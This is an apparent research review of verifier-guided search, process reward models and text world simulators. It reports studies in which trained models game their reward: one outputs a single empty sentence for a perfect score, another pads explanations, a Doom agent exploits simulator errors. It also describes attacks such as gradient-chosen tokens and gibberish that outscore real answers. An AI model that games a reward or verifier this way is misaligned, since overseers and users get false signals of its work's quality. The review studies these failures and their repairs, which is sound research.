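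To find out why, they measured the correlation between the PRM's score and whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. For most of a solution's length, it was also lower on problem sets the PRM had not been trained on. They concluded that the PRM estimates the value of early steps poorly.

Some of the drop would occur even with a perfect verifier, because an early step doesn't fully determine the outcome. Suppose half the openings lead to a right answer 40% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. A verifier that gave these exact probabilities as scores would have a correlation of only 0.2 with the final result. The drop to 0.37 therefore shows that early scores predict the outcome less well, but not how much of this is due to errors in the PRM's scores.

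These results come from one base model and one PRM. Cinquin and colleagues expect the same result with other PRMs that have similar faults, but they did not test any.

### How the two studies fit together

Yu and colleagues found a large early lead for search, while Cinquin and colleagues found none. Much of the difference comes from the baseline. A one-path search easily beats one unselected sample, but greedy search with six candidates scored about a point below best-of-8 while generating a third less text. Much of the early lead comes from using a verifier at all, whether during the search or at the end.

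The large deficits at 32 paths also don't apply directly to a system that returns one answer, which has to choose among its candidates. Best-of-8 returned a correct answer on about 91% of the problems where at least one of its eight samples was correct. If a reward model picks a correct answer less reliably than that from 32 samples, the user loses some of the extra coverage that sampling provides. When a program can check every candidate, as with formal proofs, the user gets all of the extra coverage.

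The studies agree that the cause is relying on scores for partial solutions, where the verifier is least informative. Yu and colleagues improved selection by scoring finished rollouts. Among the tree searches of Cinquin and colleagues, MCTS had the best average rank, and it used only the scores of finished solutions.

### Easy questions and rare wrong answers

Choosing among finished answers also introduces errors. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao et al., 2025) sorted MATH problems into five levels by how often the base model solved them, then compared best-of-32 with a majority vote over 32 samples. Best-of-32 did worse than the vote on easy problems and better on hard ones. MCTS showed the same pattern when it returned its highest-scoring path.

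The "harm" on easy problems is relative to majority voting, which is very accurate there. If each sample has an 80% chance of being right, the correct answer wins a majority of 32 votes more than 99.9% of the time. But about six of the 32 samples are still wrong, and best-of-32 fails whenever the verifier scores one of them above every correct sample. On hard problems, the vote usually goes to a wrong answer, so a verifier that can spot a rare correct solution can help more.

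Li and colleagues also counted how often an additional sample replaced a correct choice with a wrong one. This happened more as the number of samples grew, and more often with reward models than with voting. The highest-scoring wrong solution usually had an answer that appeared fewer than five times. Li and colleagues suggest that rare answers fall outside the reward model's training data. But wrong answers tend to be scattered, so a score unrelated to frequency could also explain these counts.

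Best-of-N became less accurate as Li and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely and samples more varied. Pass@N and the vote held steady except at high temperatures. MCTS did best with about five branches per node and shallow trees.

Their remedy, CRISP, groups complete solutions by final answer and adds up the scores in each group. One wrong solution scoring 0.95 then loses to five correct ones scoring 0.70 each, which total 3.5. If all the answers agree, CRISP stops. Otherwise it takes the opening steps of high-scoring solutions in the leading groups and samples new endings from them. With the same PRM for every method except the vote, accuracy was:

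| Method | MATH, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-3B | OlympiadBench, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64% | 57% | 31% | 16% |
| Best-of-N | 61% | 62% | 34% | 23% |
| MCTS | 71% | 57% | 31% | 19% |
| Beam search | 73% | 56% | 34% | 15% |
| CRISP | 76% | 67% | 39% | 26% |

In a separate test on MATH, CRISP generated as many tokens as best-of-N, while beam search generated 2.3 times as many. Grouping can't be the only source of CRISP's gain, because a version of best-of-N that also adds up scores by answer reached only 60% and 62% on MATH.

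Beam search beat best-of-N by 12 points on MATH with the Qwen model and lost by 6 with the Llama model. The PRM was built from a Qwen model, so it may have judged Qwen's steps more accurately, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

### Allowing for the verifier's uncertainty

A verifier could in principle signal when a step is unfamiliar. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* scores each step several times with random parts of the PRM switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. If the scores vary widely, the step is probably unlike the PRM's training data. In one example, a wrong step scored higher than a correct one (0.85 versus 0.76), but its variance was also higher (0.032 versus 0.001).

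The paper supports this with two results about regret, here the accuracy lost through bad choices. Suppose that each of T steps has a probability ε of including an unfamiliar candidate, that the search then chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ, and that each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. The expected loss is then at least

T · ε · ρ · Δ.

With ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, accuracy falls by 10 points over ten steps and by 20 points over twenty. If the search instead averages several scoring passes and increases their number in proportion to the step number, the loss grows no faster than ε · √(T ln T).

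The second result assumes that the PRM's errors average out to zero, but systematic errors don't. If the wrong step's score settles at 0.85 after many passes, the wrong step still ranks above the correct step, which scores 0.76. The theorem also adds a bonus for uncertainty to each score, but the bonus is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it can't change their order.

The practical method includes steps that the theorem does not cover. It re-scores uncertain candidates that might compete with the best reliable one, then gives more continuations to those with high average scores. An adaptive version adds a small controller, trained on MATH problems with known answers, that adjusts the settings during the search. In the experiments, 18 scoring passes count as the same amount of compute as generating one reasoning step, based on measured running times.

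They covered five base models, three PRMs and budgets from 4 to 256 candidates. Averaging the published MATH-500 results over base models and budgets gives:

| PRM | Best-of-N | Beam search | DORA | Uncertainty-aware, fixed | Uncertainty-aware, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 61.4% | 57.4% | 61.7% | 64.9% | 67.0% |
| Skywork, 1.5B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 74.6% |
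| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 65.7% | 68.8% | 72.5% | 73.7% | 75.6% |

DORA, the strongest competing method, divides its budget among distinct lines of reasoning. Across all three PRMs, the adaptive version scores 3.6 points higher than DORA, and the fixed version scores 1.8 points higher. (The paper's text gives the adaptive version an average of 73.73%, but its detailed figures average 72.4%.) On AIME 2024, the adaptive version averaged 17.4% and DORA 13.6%, a difference of about one problem out of 30.

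Removing the uncertainty estimates from the fixed version lowered performance by 6.8 points with Llama-3.1-8B and the Math-Shepherd PRM, but by only 2.1 points with Qwen2.5-7B and the Qwen PRM, which are more closely matched.

The columns for best-of-N and beam search help reconcile the other studies. Beam search trailed best-of-N by 4 points with the Math-Shepherd PRM and led by about 3 with the other two. Yu and colleagues trained their PRMs on the *Math-Shepherd* data, so part of the deficit they found may come from that data. The base model's strength also mattered. With Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest of the five base models, best-of-N beat beam search with all three PRMs, by 0.5 to 4.8 points. Cinquin and colleagues, who also found no gain from beam search, used a strong base model too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a minimum of 90% reward-model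 accuracy for MCTS without accounting for the base model.

### Equal token budgets in 2026

The most favourable recent comparison for search fixes the number of tokens the base model may write. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, argue that ordinary tree search wastes its last tokens on new branches it has no room to finish. Their method, BG-MCTS, tracks the share of the budget that remains,

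ρ = 1 − tokens used / budget,

and multiplies the bonus for little-visited branches by ρ. After 24,000 of 30,000 tokens, the bonus is a fifth of its original size. As ρ falls, the method also adds a growing bonus for deeper partial solutions, so the search starts broad and ends by completing its best attempts.

With Llama-3.1-8B, and with every method returning its highest-scoring answer, the results averaged over three runs were:

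| Method | MATH Level 5: 10,000 tokens | 20,000 | 30,000 | AIME 2024–25: 10,000 tokens | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 39.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary MCTS | 33.3% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 3.9% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| BG-MCTS | 39.3% | 46.5% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 8.3% | 10.6% |

On MATH, ordinary MCTS scored lower than sampling at every budget, although the gap narrowed from 6 points to 2 as the budget grew. Yu and colleagues found the opposite trend for beam search. The difference may be because MCTS can return to neglected branches. BG-MCTS did better than ordinary MCTS, but its advantage over sampling on MATH disappeared by 30,000 tokens. On AIME, both tree searches beat sampling at 20,000 and 30,000 tokens, but by at most three problems out of 60. The budget excludes the reward model's computation, which is greater for tree search because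 it scores every step.

A search method that prunes too aggressively may be unable to use a larger budget. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila and Maurya, 2026) tested two tree searches with Llama models at budgets from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. One, SSDP, merges partial solutions with similar meanings. It reached candidate answers quickly but often ran out of branches to extend, so it could not use any remaining tokens.

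These experiments provide little evidence about models that reason at length before answering. Miyamoto and colleagues included Qwen3-32B but switched off its reasoning mode because it used up much of the token budget. Li and colleagues provided more relevant evidence by comparing CRISP with models of the same size that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's output. With 7 billion parameters, CRISP scored 79% on MATH and the reasoning model scored 88%. CRISP led by 7 points on commonsense questions and 9 on logic puzzles, and was level on social reasoning. The paper highlights a 10% gain over reasoning models, which is the average on the three non-mathematical tests for models with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH, the reasoning model of that size led CRISP by 20 points.

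## Attempts to fool the reward model on purpose

Verifiers misjudge some of the text that an ordinary search produces, and a deliberate attack can find flaws that a modest search would rarely reach. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs with increasingly strong attacks. They edited existing solutions, then used gradients to find tokens that raise a score, and finally trained a language model to get high scores.

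Tiwari and colleagues scored a whole solution by the score of its last step when they used Skywork-1.5B and Skywork-7B, because these two PRMs estimate the chance of a right answer. For the third PRM, Qwen-7B, they used the lowest step score, because it is designed to find the first wrong step.

### Edited solutions

Tiwari and colleagues built PRM-BiasBench from ProcessBench by pairing thousands of solutions with edited versions. GPT-4o made and checked the edits, and the researchers inspected pairs whose score changed by more than 0.5. A good PRM should ignore four kinds of edit that leave the reasoning intact and sharply lower the score for four others that break it. One edit that breaks the reasoning changes the distance to Jeff's work in the problem from 3 miles to 8 but keeps a solution that uses 3. Another kind inserts an assumption that nothing in the problem supports, such as that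 two numbers are both greater than 20.

| Edit | Average change, Skywork-7B | Average change, Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Make it wordier | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Make it more concise | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Swap the question for another | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Remove the question | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.45 | −0.85 |
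| Insert an invented assumption | −0.15 | −0.78 |

Rewording solutions barely changed either PRM's scores, so on ordinary text they don't seem to favour long solutions or particular phrases. Skywork-7B missed many invented assumptions. When a solution contained one, Qwen-7B's score tended to fall by either a full point or almost nothing.

The results for swapped questions are inconsistent. According to the paper's main text, Skywork-7B typically lowers its score by about 0.8 and Qwen-7B by almost nothing, but the averages show a larger drop for Qwen-7B. Given the published average and spread for Skywork-7B, at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. Either way, Qwen-7B often accepted a solution to a different problem. This fits its training, because every step of a solution can be valid even if the solution answers another question.

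Small average drops in score matter to a search because a single flawed candidate that keeps its high score can mislead it. But some of the edits may be harmless. A solution that never uses its invented assumption can still reach the right answer, so a PRM that estimates the chance of success should still score it highly.

### Tokens chosen by gradient

Tiwari and colleagues added up to 100 tokens to each flawed solution to raise its score. Their method starts with a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each added position, adjusts it by following the gradient of the reward, and gradually narrows it to one token. They optimised the tokens on eight solutions to AIME 2024 problems, then added the same tokens to eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems.

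| PRM | 2024 solutions, unaltered | With 100 tokens | 2025 solutions, unaltered | With 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The tokens that fooled Skywork-1.5B were mostly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". They worked almost as well on the new solutions, so the weakness was general. The larger Skywork model was much harder to fool.

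Qwen-7B's falling score is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Text added after a wrong step can't raise that step's score, so Tiwari and colleagues inserted the tokens between the question and the solution. Inserting a single token there cut the score on the 2024 solutions from 0.658 to 0.355. The insertion itself seems to have disrupted the scoring, and a better attack might avoid this. The study also used only eight solutions for optimisation and eight for testing.

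### Training a model to earn high scores

Tiwari and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems, with the score from a process reward model (PRM) as the only reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen-7B as the PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

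The two PRMs led to very different hacks. Under Skywork-1.5B, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. Under Qwen-7B, it gave every problem the same response: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so a verifier that only detects wrong steps would not lower its score.

To measure how much of the reward gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the Skywork-trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, and it fell to 0.472 after the rewording. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% can't reflect much better mathematics, since the model solved almost none of even its training problems.

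Rewording had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 with Skywork-7B. The two tests used Skywork models of different sizes, but the contrast suggests that style can have little effect on a PRM's scores for ordinary text and still raise them for text that training has pushed towards a high score.

The AIME problems were too hard for this model from the start. Its accuracy was 3% to 4%, or about one problem in 30, so it could hardly fall. The runs show that the reward can rise without better answers, but not how much the training would harm a capable model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a case in which accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 71% to 31% when a PRM supplied the reward.

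In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control rules. They could compute the true reward exactly because a program worked out which facts determined each decision. One flawed verifier checked whether the cited facts were enough to fix the decision, but not whether they were all relevant. Training with this verifier raised the proxy reward to 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The same amount of training with the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871. The model trained with the flawed verifier had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three determined the decision.

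### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The models trained in *Reward Under Attack* still wrote readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction and attacked reward models for chat. Its attacking model writes an answer as a series of token numbers, which a fixed mapping turns into different tokens, making the text nonsense. The reward model scores the result, and reinforcement learning adjusts the attacking model to raise the score. The attack needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

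The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Zhang and colleagues compared eight responses to each of 100 prompts with GPT-5's answers:

| Text | Mean score | Responses scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Gibberish, token numbers read with another model's vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% |
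| Gibberish, token numbers shuffled at random | 43.8 | 100% |

On a Bradley-Terry scale, the gap between 43.8 and 17.5 implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. One gibberish response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog repeats programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule". The attacks also succeeded 93% and 98% of the time against a reward model built from Qwen.

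Random tokens scored badly, so the reward model does not overrate all unfamiliar text. The attack had to find particular patterns, and with one mapping, their length also mattered. The first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about 7 on average, but the full 2,048 scored over 30.

### Which attacks a search could reproduce

A search that selects among samples can return only what the base model writes. If the base model gave every token in a 2,048-token piece of gibberish a probability of 10%, it would write that piece only once in 10^2,048 attempts on average, so best-of-N would effectively never find it. For such a search, gibberish and optimised tokens show a worst case. They are more relevant to methods that use the reward's gradient to propose text, such as Lin and Zhang's nudging tokens, because those methods could produce similar text.

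Language models misread numbers and make unsupported assumptions on their own, so a search also meets mistakes like those in the edited solutions. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a solution requires x to be at least 5 and at most −5. No number meets both conditions, but the PRM scored the step 0.973, and the final answer was wrong.

The hacks that models learn through reinforcement learning can also appear in a search if the base model sometimes writes them. For example, if the model occasionally stops after an empty opening sentence, a large enough set of samples will probably include an answer that ends there. Snell and colleagues saw something similar when their beam searches returned solutions of only one or two steps.

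Gupta and Joshi review work in which single symbols and common opening phrases led language models used as judges to accept wrong answers, at average rates of 81% for Llama-3-70B and 15% for GPT-4o. Searches in which the base model rates its own steps, as in RAP, could have the same weakness.

Arunkumar and colleagues propose measuring a verifier's selection error before using it, meaning the probability that it scores the worse of two texts higher, with ties counted as half. The verifier that failed to detect padding had a selection error of 21% on their test texts. Another, which checked only whether the decision was right, had an error of 50%. In training, this second verifier soon gave almost every answer the maximum score, so the model stopped learning. In best-of-N, it would choose at random among the answers with the right decision.

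### Training on pairs of steps

A PRM that scores each step separately can reject a solution for a mistake that the next step corrects. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Hierarchical Reward Model (HRM), which adds pairs of consecutive steps to the training data. A pair gets a positive label whenever its second step has one, even if the first step was wrong. Two neutral steps in a row get a negative label, to discourage text that makes no progress. During search, the HRM still scores one step at a time.

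Wang and colleagues trained an ORM, a PRM and an HRM on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. With Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct as the base model, the accuracy was:

| Candidates, N | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 62% | 68% | 66% | 66% | 63% |
| PRM | 70% | 64% | 61% | 59% | 58% |
| HRM | 72% | 71% | 74% | 80% | 80% |

The paper calls all three methods best-of-N, but only the ORM selected among complete answers. The PRM and HRM selected the best of N candidates at every step, which is a greedy search and optimizes much harder against the scores.

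The contrast is large, but the test seems to have had only about 90 problems, since the published figures are all multiples of 1/90. If so, the PRM's score fell by 11 problems between N = 2 and N = 24, and the HRM's rose by seven.

The PRM's decline mostly disappeared in other experiments. On 500 MATH problems with a smaller base model, accuracy with the PRM rose from 46.8% with two candidates to 68.8% with 512, while accuracy with the HRM rose from 49.0% to 73.6%. On GSM8K, the two ended less than a point apart. The HRM often helps, but the dramatic first result is not typical.

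In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) called the HRM the most robust to reward hacking. The 2026 version makes the narrower claim that the HRM's evaluations are the most stable and reliable. Wang and colleagues did not train a language model against the HRM's scores, so the HRM has not been tested under the kind of training that produced the one-sentence answers to AIME problems.

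### Adjusting for features linked to hacking

Song and colleagues' Causal Reward Adjustment (CRA) corrects the scores of an existing PRM without retraining it. They assume that features unrelated to correctness, such as a familiar phrase, can raise a step's score. To find these features, CRA uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break the PRM's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

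Song and colleagues labelled steps from beam searches as hacking if they were wrong but scored highly, and as normal otherwise. They then picked out features with clearly different average activity in the two groups. To adjust a step's score, CRA sets a suspect feature to each of several values z, recalculates the PRM's score, and averages the results according to how common each value is:

adjusted score = Σ_z P(z) · score(step with the feature set to z).

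Suppose a feature is present in 20% of steps. A flawed step with the feature scores 0.90, but would score 0.60 without it. A sound step without the feature scores 0.70, but would score 0.95 with it. Weighting these scores by how often the feature is absent or present gives adjusted scores of 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.66 for the flawed step and 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.75 for the sound one. The search now ranks the sound step higher.

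Song and colleagues tested CRA with three base models and two PRMs, using beam search with four paths. CRA improved accuracy in every combination, raising the average from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Switching to a better PRM helped more. Replacing the *Math-Shepherd* verifier with a Qwen PRM, without any adjustment, added 4.4 points on MATH.

The adjustment lowered the scores of hacking steps by only about 0.04 on average. With a reduction of that size, the impossible condition on x would still score about 0.93. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the selected features carried some information about hacking.

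The selection method may pick out features that accompany high scores in general, including deserved ones, because every step in the hacking group has a high score while the normal group includes steps with low scores. The method also needs labelled examples of hacking, and it can't adjust for a feature that those examples don't reveal.

### Repairs tested under attack

The published tests of the HRM and CRA did not include an attacker who knew of the repair. In both cases the search maximised the repaired score, which is a mild form of such a test, but an attacker could also train against that score or look for features that CRA does not adjust.

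*HARVE* (2026) describes a related repair that removes directions linked to known hacks from the final layer of a reward model. The repair improved results for eight reward models on a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers. A fixed set of pairs can't show whether an attacker would find other directions to exploit. Gupta and Joshi similarly complain that most repairs for verifiers used in training have been tested against only one kind of error.

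*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) makes attacks on the process reward model (PRM) part of its training. A generator rewrites correct steps and gets a reward when a rewritten step is wrong but the PRM accepts it. A program compares each rewritten step with a reference solution to decide whether it is wrong. The PRM gets a reward for classifying steps correctly. The two models train in turns, so the generator keeps attacking the latest PRM.

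Juneja and colleagues report that their PRM raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points over the strongest other PRM they tested, but the gains in their published scores on the individual mathematics tests average about 2.3 points. Using their PRM as a reward for reinforcement learning raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.8% to 86.8%, while using the other PRM raised it to 83.0%. Training against an ordinary PRM did not cause a collapse in this setting, so the experiment can't show that adversarial training prevents one.

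The main experiments did not train a new attacker against the finished PRM. The PRM still accepted some solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions did not hold, such as using the alternating series test on a series that did not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator had trouble producing such errors. The training also covered only plausible wrong steps, so it gives little evidence of how the PRM handles gibberish. Zhang and colleagues leave defences against gibberish to future work.

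In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) add a detector instead of changing the reward model. One model learns to exploit a frozen reward model, while another learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. A detector trained in one domain also helped suppress exploits in others.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests repaired reward models more directly by training new language models against their scores, which can expose the reward models' remaining flaws. The new models stayed closer to the original model than those trained with the unrepaired reward model, and another language model, acting as judge, preferred their answers. However, the test concerned chat answers, and the judge may share some of those flaws.

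## Tests of whether the simulated states are right

A planner that plans over predicted states can choose a bad plan even with a perfect reward, if the world model wrongly predicts the plan's result. RAP's goal count in Blocksworld has this weakness because it relies on predicted states.

### How small errors grow

Errors build up over a plan because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake. The probability that it gets all ten steps of a plan right is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step, the probability is about 90% for ten steps and 60% for fifty.

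Real errors may do less damage than this, since a mistake about an object the plan never uses is harmless. They may also do more, because after one mistake the model has to continue from a state that might be impossible.

Choosing among many plans makes the problem worse. Suppose a planner considers 50 plans, of which one works. The simulator passes the working plan 90% of the time and each of the other 49 plans 5% of the time. On average, it passes 0.9 plans that work and 2.45 that don't. Only about one in four of the plans it passes works, even though it classifies about 95% of all plans correctly.

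| Plans considered | Plans that work | False pass rate | Expected true passes | Expected false passes | Share of passed plans that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 2.45 | 27% |
| 50 | 1 | 1% | 0.9 | 0.49 | 65% |
| 50 | 5 | 5% | 4.5 | 2.25 | 67% |
| 500 | 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 24.95 | 3% |

Recognising the working plan every time would raise the first row only to 29%. Reducing false passes or proposing better plans helps far more.

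### An agent that exploited its simulator

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is a clear early demonstration of a planner's equivalent of reward hacking. It uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network on 10,000 games of random play to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the game simulated by this network and tested it in the real game.

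In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. It could also make a fireball vanish as it formed by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a controller like this tends to reach situations unlike the training data, where the simulator is wrong. Their controller could also read the simulator's internal state, which made these errors easier for it to find.

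Their remedy was to add randomness. The simulator predicts a probability distribution over the next image, and a temperature setting controls how widely it samples from that distribution. At higher temperatures, a trick that depends on a particular wrong prediction works less reliably.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
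| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller had nearly perfect scores in the simulator but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 0.10, the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did, so it barely needed a trick to survive. At 1.30, its scores in the real game were lower on average than at 1.15, but varied less. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that too much randomness would make the simulated game too hard to learn from. The simulator's scores fell steadily as the temperature rose, so finding the best setting, 1.15, required tests in the real game.

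For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed letting the trained agent play the real game, retraining the simulator on what happened, and repeating. The simulator then gets data from the situations the agent's actions lead to.

### Wrong outcomes and wrong scores

In the Doom experiment, the reward measured survival, which was what the researchers wanted. The agent exploited an error in the predicted outcome, whereas reward hacking exploits an error in the scoring. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, similarly separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their training environment. The Doom agent stopped the monsters from firing, which looks more like breaking a constraint than gaming a signal.

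Strong optimisation finds errors in both reward models and state predictions, often on inputs unlike the training data. But a better reward model doesn't help if the state it scores is wrong. Errors in predicted states can also be easier to detect. Once the system has acted, it can compare the prediction with what happened, whereas the true reward of an answer may remain unknown even when the answer is complete. However, this comparison covers only the action taken, so it can't reveal a good plan that was rejected because the simulator mispredicted its outcome.

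### GPT-4 as a game simulator

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) measured how well GPT-4 predicted states in 31 text games about everyday and scientific situations. The model received an action, usually the rules of the game, and the current state as a structured list of objects and their properties. It then had to write the next state, which counted as correct only if it matched the real game. The test used 2,954 transitions, about half of which left the state unchanged.

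When something did change, GPT-4 predicted the whole next state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. Its best result was 77.1% for the direct effects of an action, such as a tap being on after someone turns it on, and 49.7% for changes the environment then makes by itself, such as water filling a cup under the tap. Many errors involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, for example in updating a temperature.

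GPT-4 was much better at judging progress than at predicting states. Given the rules and the true next state, it correctly determined the game's score and whether the game was over in 92.1% of cases. The tasks differ in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that a planner using GPT-4 in these games would have had more trouble predicting states than scoring them.

In a small comparison, four of the researchers averaged 80% on transitions where GPT-4 scored 49%. The gap may be smaller over all the games, because the researchers drew the sample from five games on which GPT-4 did especially badly and chose it so that GPT-4 would fail about half the time.

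Wang and colleagues point out that with 59.9% accuracy per step, a simulation would have less than a 1% chance of being entirely correct after ten steps. This calculation assumes that every step changes something and that every property of every object matters. But a plan to boil water can still work if GPT-4 makes a wrong prediction about a lamp, so the figure is a better measure of how reliably GPT-4 simulates everything than of how useful it is for a particular plan.

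### Newer measurements of fidelity

Training on recorded interactions has produced much more accurate simulators. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes Word2World, a project that trained language models on five text environments. The trained models predicted about 99% of single steps correctly in the household tasks of ALFWorld and the simulated experiments of SciWorld. Accuracy was markedly lower in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where pages and products vary far more.

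The amount of data needed also depended on how open the environment was. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, accuracy stopped improving after about 20,000 recorded trajectories. It was still rising at 70,000 in WebShop and at 160,000 in a collection of software tools.

These results and GPT-4's come from different environments, so the difference between them doesn't directly measure progress. *RLVR-World* (2025) used the same text games as Wang and colleagues. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for predicting the next state correctly. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised accuracy by 34.7 points on transitions that changed nothing and by 8.9 points on those that changed something. The small model's overall accuracy then rivalled GPT-4's, but the model was still worse at predicting changes. Overall accuracy can therefore overstate a simulator's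 usefulness, since one that always predicted "nothing happens" would be right on every unchanged transition but useless for planning.

A more direct measure for planning is the consistency ratio, which Li and colleagues define as the share of trajectories successful in the world model that also succeed in the real environment. In the example with 50 plans, this share is about 27%. The reported ratios stay high in structured environments but drop in open-ended ones unless something such as real observations anchors the simulation.

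A prediction can also mislead an agent even when its text is close to the truth. A predicted shop page might be nearly identical to the real one but omit the product that the agent is looking for. Li and colleagues describe a training method, BehR, that shows a fixed agent the predicted page and the real page, and compares the probabilities the agent gives to the recorded next action. The world model gets a higher reward when the difference is smaller. This kept single-step accuracy about the same but considerably improved agreement between simulated and real task success.

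The survey also cites tests of computer-use agents. Language models identified the correct next state more than 75% of the time, but their accuracy rarely exceeded 65% when predicting how well a full procedure would work. Supplying relevant tutorials made simulations useful for up to three steps, after which performance declined.

### Planning over predicted web pages

Web agents provide a practical test because they can either predict a page or open it. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) first tested how well four leading models of the time understood the effects of their actions by giving each model a page and an action and asking which of two pages would follow. The wrong option was a similar page from the same session. The models averaged 54.75% accuracy, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

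In a second test, the models had to pick the right action from ten. GPT-4o chose correctly 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% when it also saw the real page that each action would lead to. Accurate predictions could therefore help a great deal, but better simulation would not have prevented the 27% of choices that GPT-4o got wrong even with the real pages.

Chae and colleagues trained a world model to predict only what changes on a page after an action. A page in their data took about 4,000 tokens to describe, and most of it usually stayed the same after a click. Their program matches the elements of two successive pages and lists those that were added, deleted or updated. A language model turns the list into a short description, which becomes the training target. When the agent runs, the world model describes the result of each proposed action, another model scores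 the descriptions, and the agent takes the action whose description scores highest.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar procedure but doesn't require training a new model. Its system, WebDreamer, prompts a language model to describe what each action would do. GPT-4o then rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages several ratings. It takes the action with the highest average, observes the real page that results and repeats the process. Simulating one step ahead worked best.

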